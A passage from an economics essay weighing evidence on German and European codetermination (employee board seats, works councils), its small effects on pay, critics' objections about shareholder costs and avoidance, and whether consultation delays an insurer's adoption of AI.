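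If a lack of votes is the reason, effects should be larger where employees have more seats. The evidence is thin and mixed. Since 1951, coal and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees have had equal representation with no casting vote for shareholders. By one estimate, this raised wages by about 6 percent. Where employees hold half the seats but shareholders can break ties, one study found slightly lower wages in return for protection from layoffs. The insurer, with 3,000 employees, would belong to this second group. Most corporations in the 1994 comparison had fewer than 500 employees, so that study is a poor guide to what the insurer's employee directors could achieve.

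Jäger, Schoefer and Heining found that employee directors had no larger effect on pay in industries where fewer companies followed union pay agreements. A larger effect would be expected there if these agreements, which set minimum pay for whole industries in Germany, left little for a company's board to change. Their estimates were somewhat higher where works councils were common, which suggests that board seats and works councils may reinforce each other rather than duplicate each other's work, although the difference could be chance.

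Managers may also listen to employees whether or not the law requires it. In a 2019 European survey, about 65 percent of managers in workplaces without formal representation said employees had at least moderate influence over decisions about working conditions. In workplaces with representatives, 45 percent of managers said the same of the representatives. But these answers are weak evidence, because managers who deal with formal representatives may have a stricter idea of influence.

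A related explanation for the small effects is that managers and employees in Germany and the Nordic countries cooperate unusually well, and would do so without codetermination. But the effects were also small in France, where unions and employers are much more hostile to each other, so cooperation can't be the whole explanation (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*).

Codetermination might have created some of that cooperation over several decades. Comparisons between German companies would then miss much of its effect, because companies without employee directors would also benefit from the cooperation. The study of ten national reforms found no fall in strikes, but it covered only the ten years after each reform.

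The worker representatives' lack of votes seems the best explanation for the small effects on pay and strategy. It fits what the representatives report, and it does not depend on one country's unions or customs. It is also consistent with the improvements in job security in Finland and France, which managers could agree to without giving up control.

### Objections from critics

Critics can object that these studies leave out costs to shareholders. The German study found no clear effect on profitability, but it had no data on dividends or share prices. Employees hold half the board seats at German companies with more than 2,000 employees, and the 2021 review cites a study that found these companies had much lower market values than companies just below that size. If the extra employee seats cost shareholders that much, many companies would probably try to stay just below 2,000 employees,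 but researchers have found no unusual cluster there.

Jensen and Meckling also asked why companies rarely adopt codetermination voluntarily if it does no harm. One answer is that owners may refuse a change that makes the company more productive but leaves them with less. Suppose a company produces a surplus of $100 million and its owners keep 80 percent. If codetermination raised the surplus to $104 million but cut the owners' share to 75 percent, they would receive $78 million instead of $80 million.

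Some owners try to avoid codetermination. Companies don't cluster below the thresholds in Finland, Norway or France either, but that only rules out avoidance by staying small. Owners can also turn their company into a European Company, which can usually keep its existing level of employee representation as it grows. These companies have no reason to stay small, so a search for clusters would miss them. The 1994 comparison avoids much of this problem, because corporations that had to keep their employee directors would also have had to keep them after becoming European Companies.

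Employers can also discourage employees from using their rights. In 2016 only about 9 percent of eligible German workplaces had a works council, mostly because small workplaces rarely elect one. Finnish employees who had no representation in eligible companies most often said this was because their employer opposed it.

Many managers, however, do not oppose employee representation on boards. In a survey of German executives, 71 percent opposed abolishing the requirement that employees hold one-third of board seats. The executives were more negative about giving employees half the seats, and employers' associations officially oppose any requirement for employee board seats.

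The most important objection for AI is that consultation takes time. Studies of investment mostly measure how much equipment companies own rather than how soon they buy it, so they could miss a delay of several months. Such a delay probably does more harm when the technology improves quickly and competitors already use it.

Defenders can reply that employees often know about problems managers have missed, which may be why output per employee rose in Finland. Suppose that during six months of works council talks, the insurer's handlers pointed out a flaw that would have led the system to pay 7,500 invalid claims of $2,000 each. Fixing it would save $15 million, as much as the delay cost. But the insurer could also learn about such flaws by asking its handlers directly, and handlers who expected to lose their jobs would have little reason to help.
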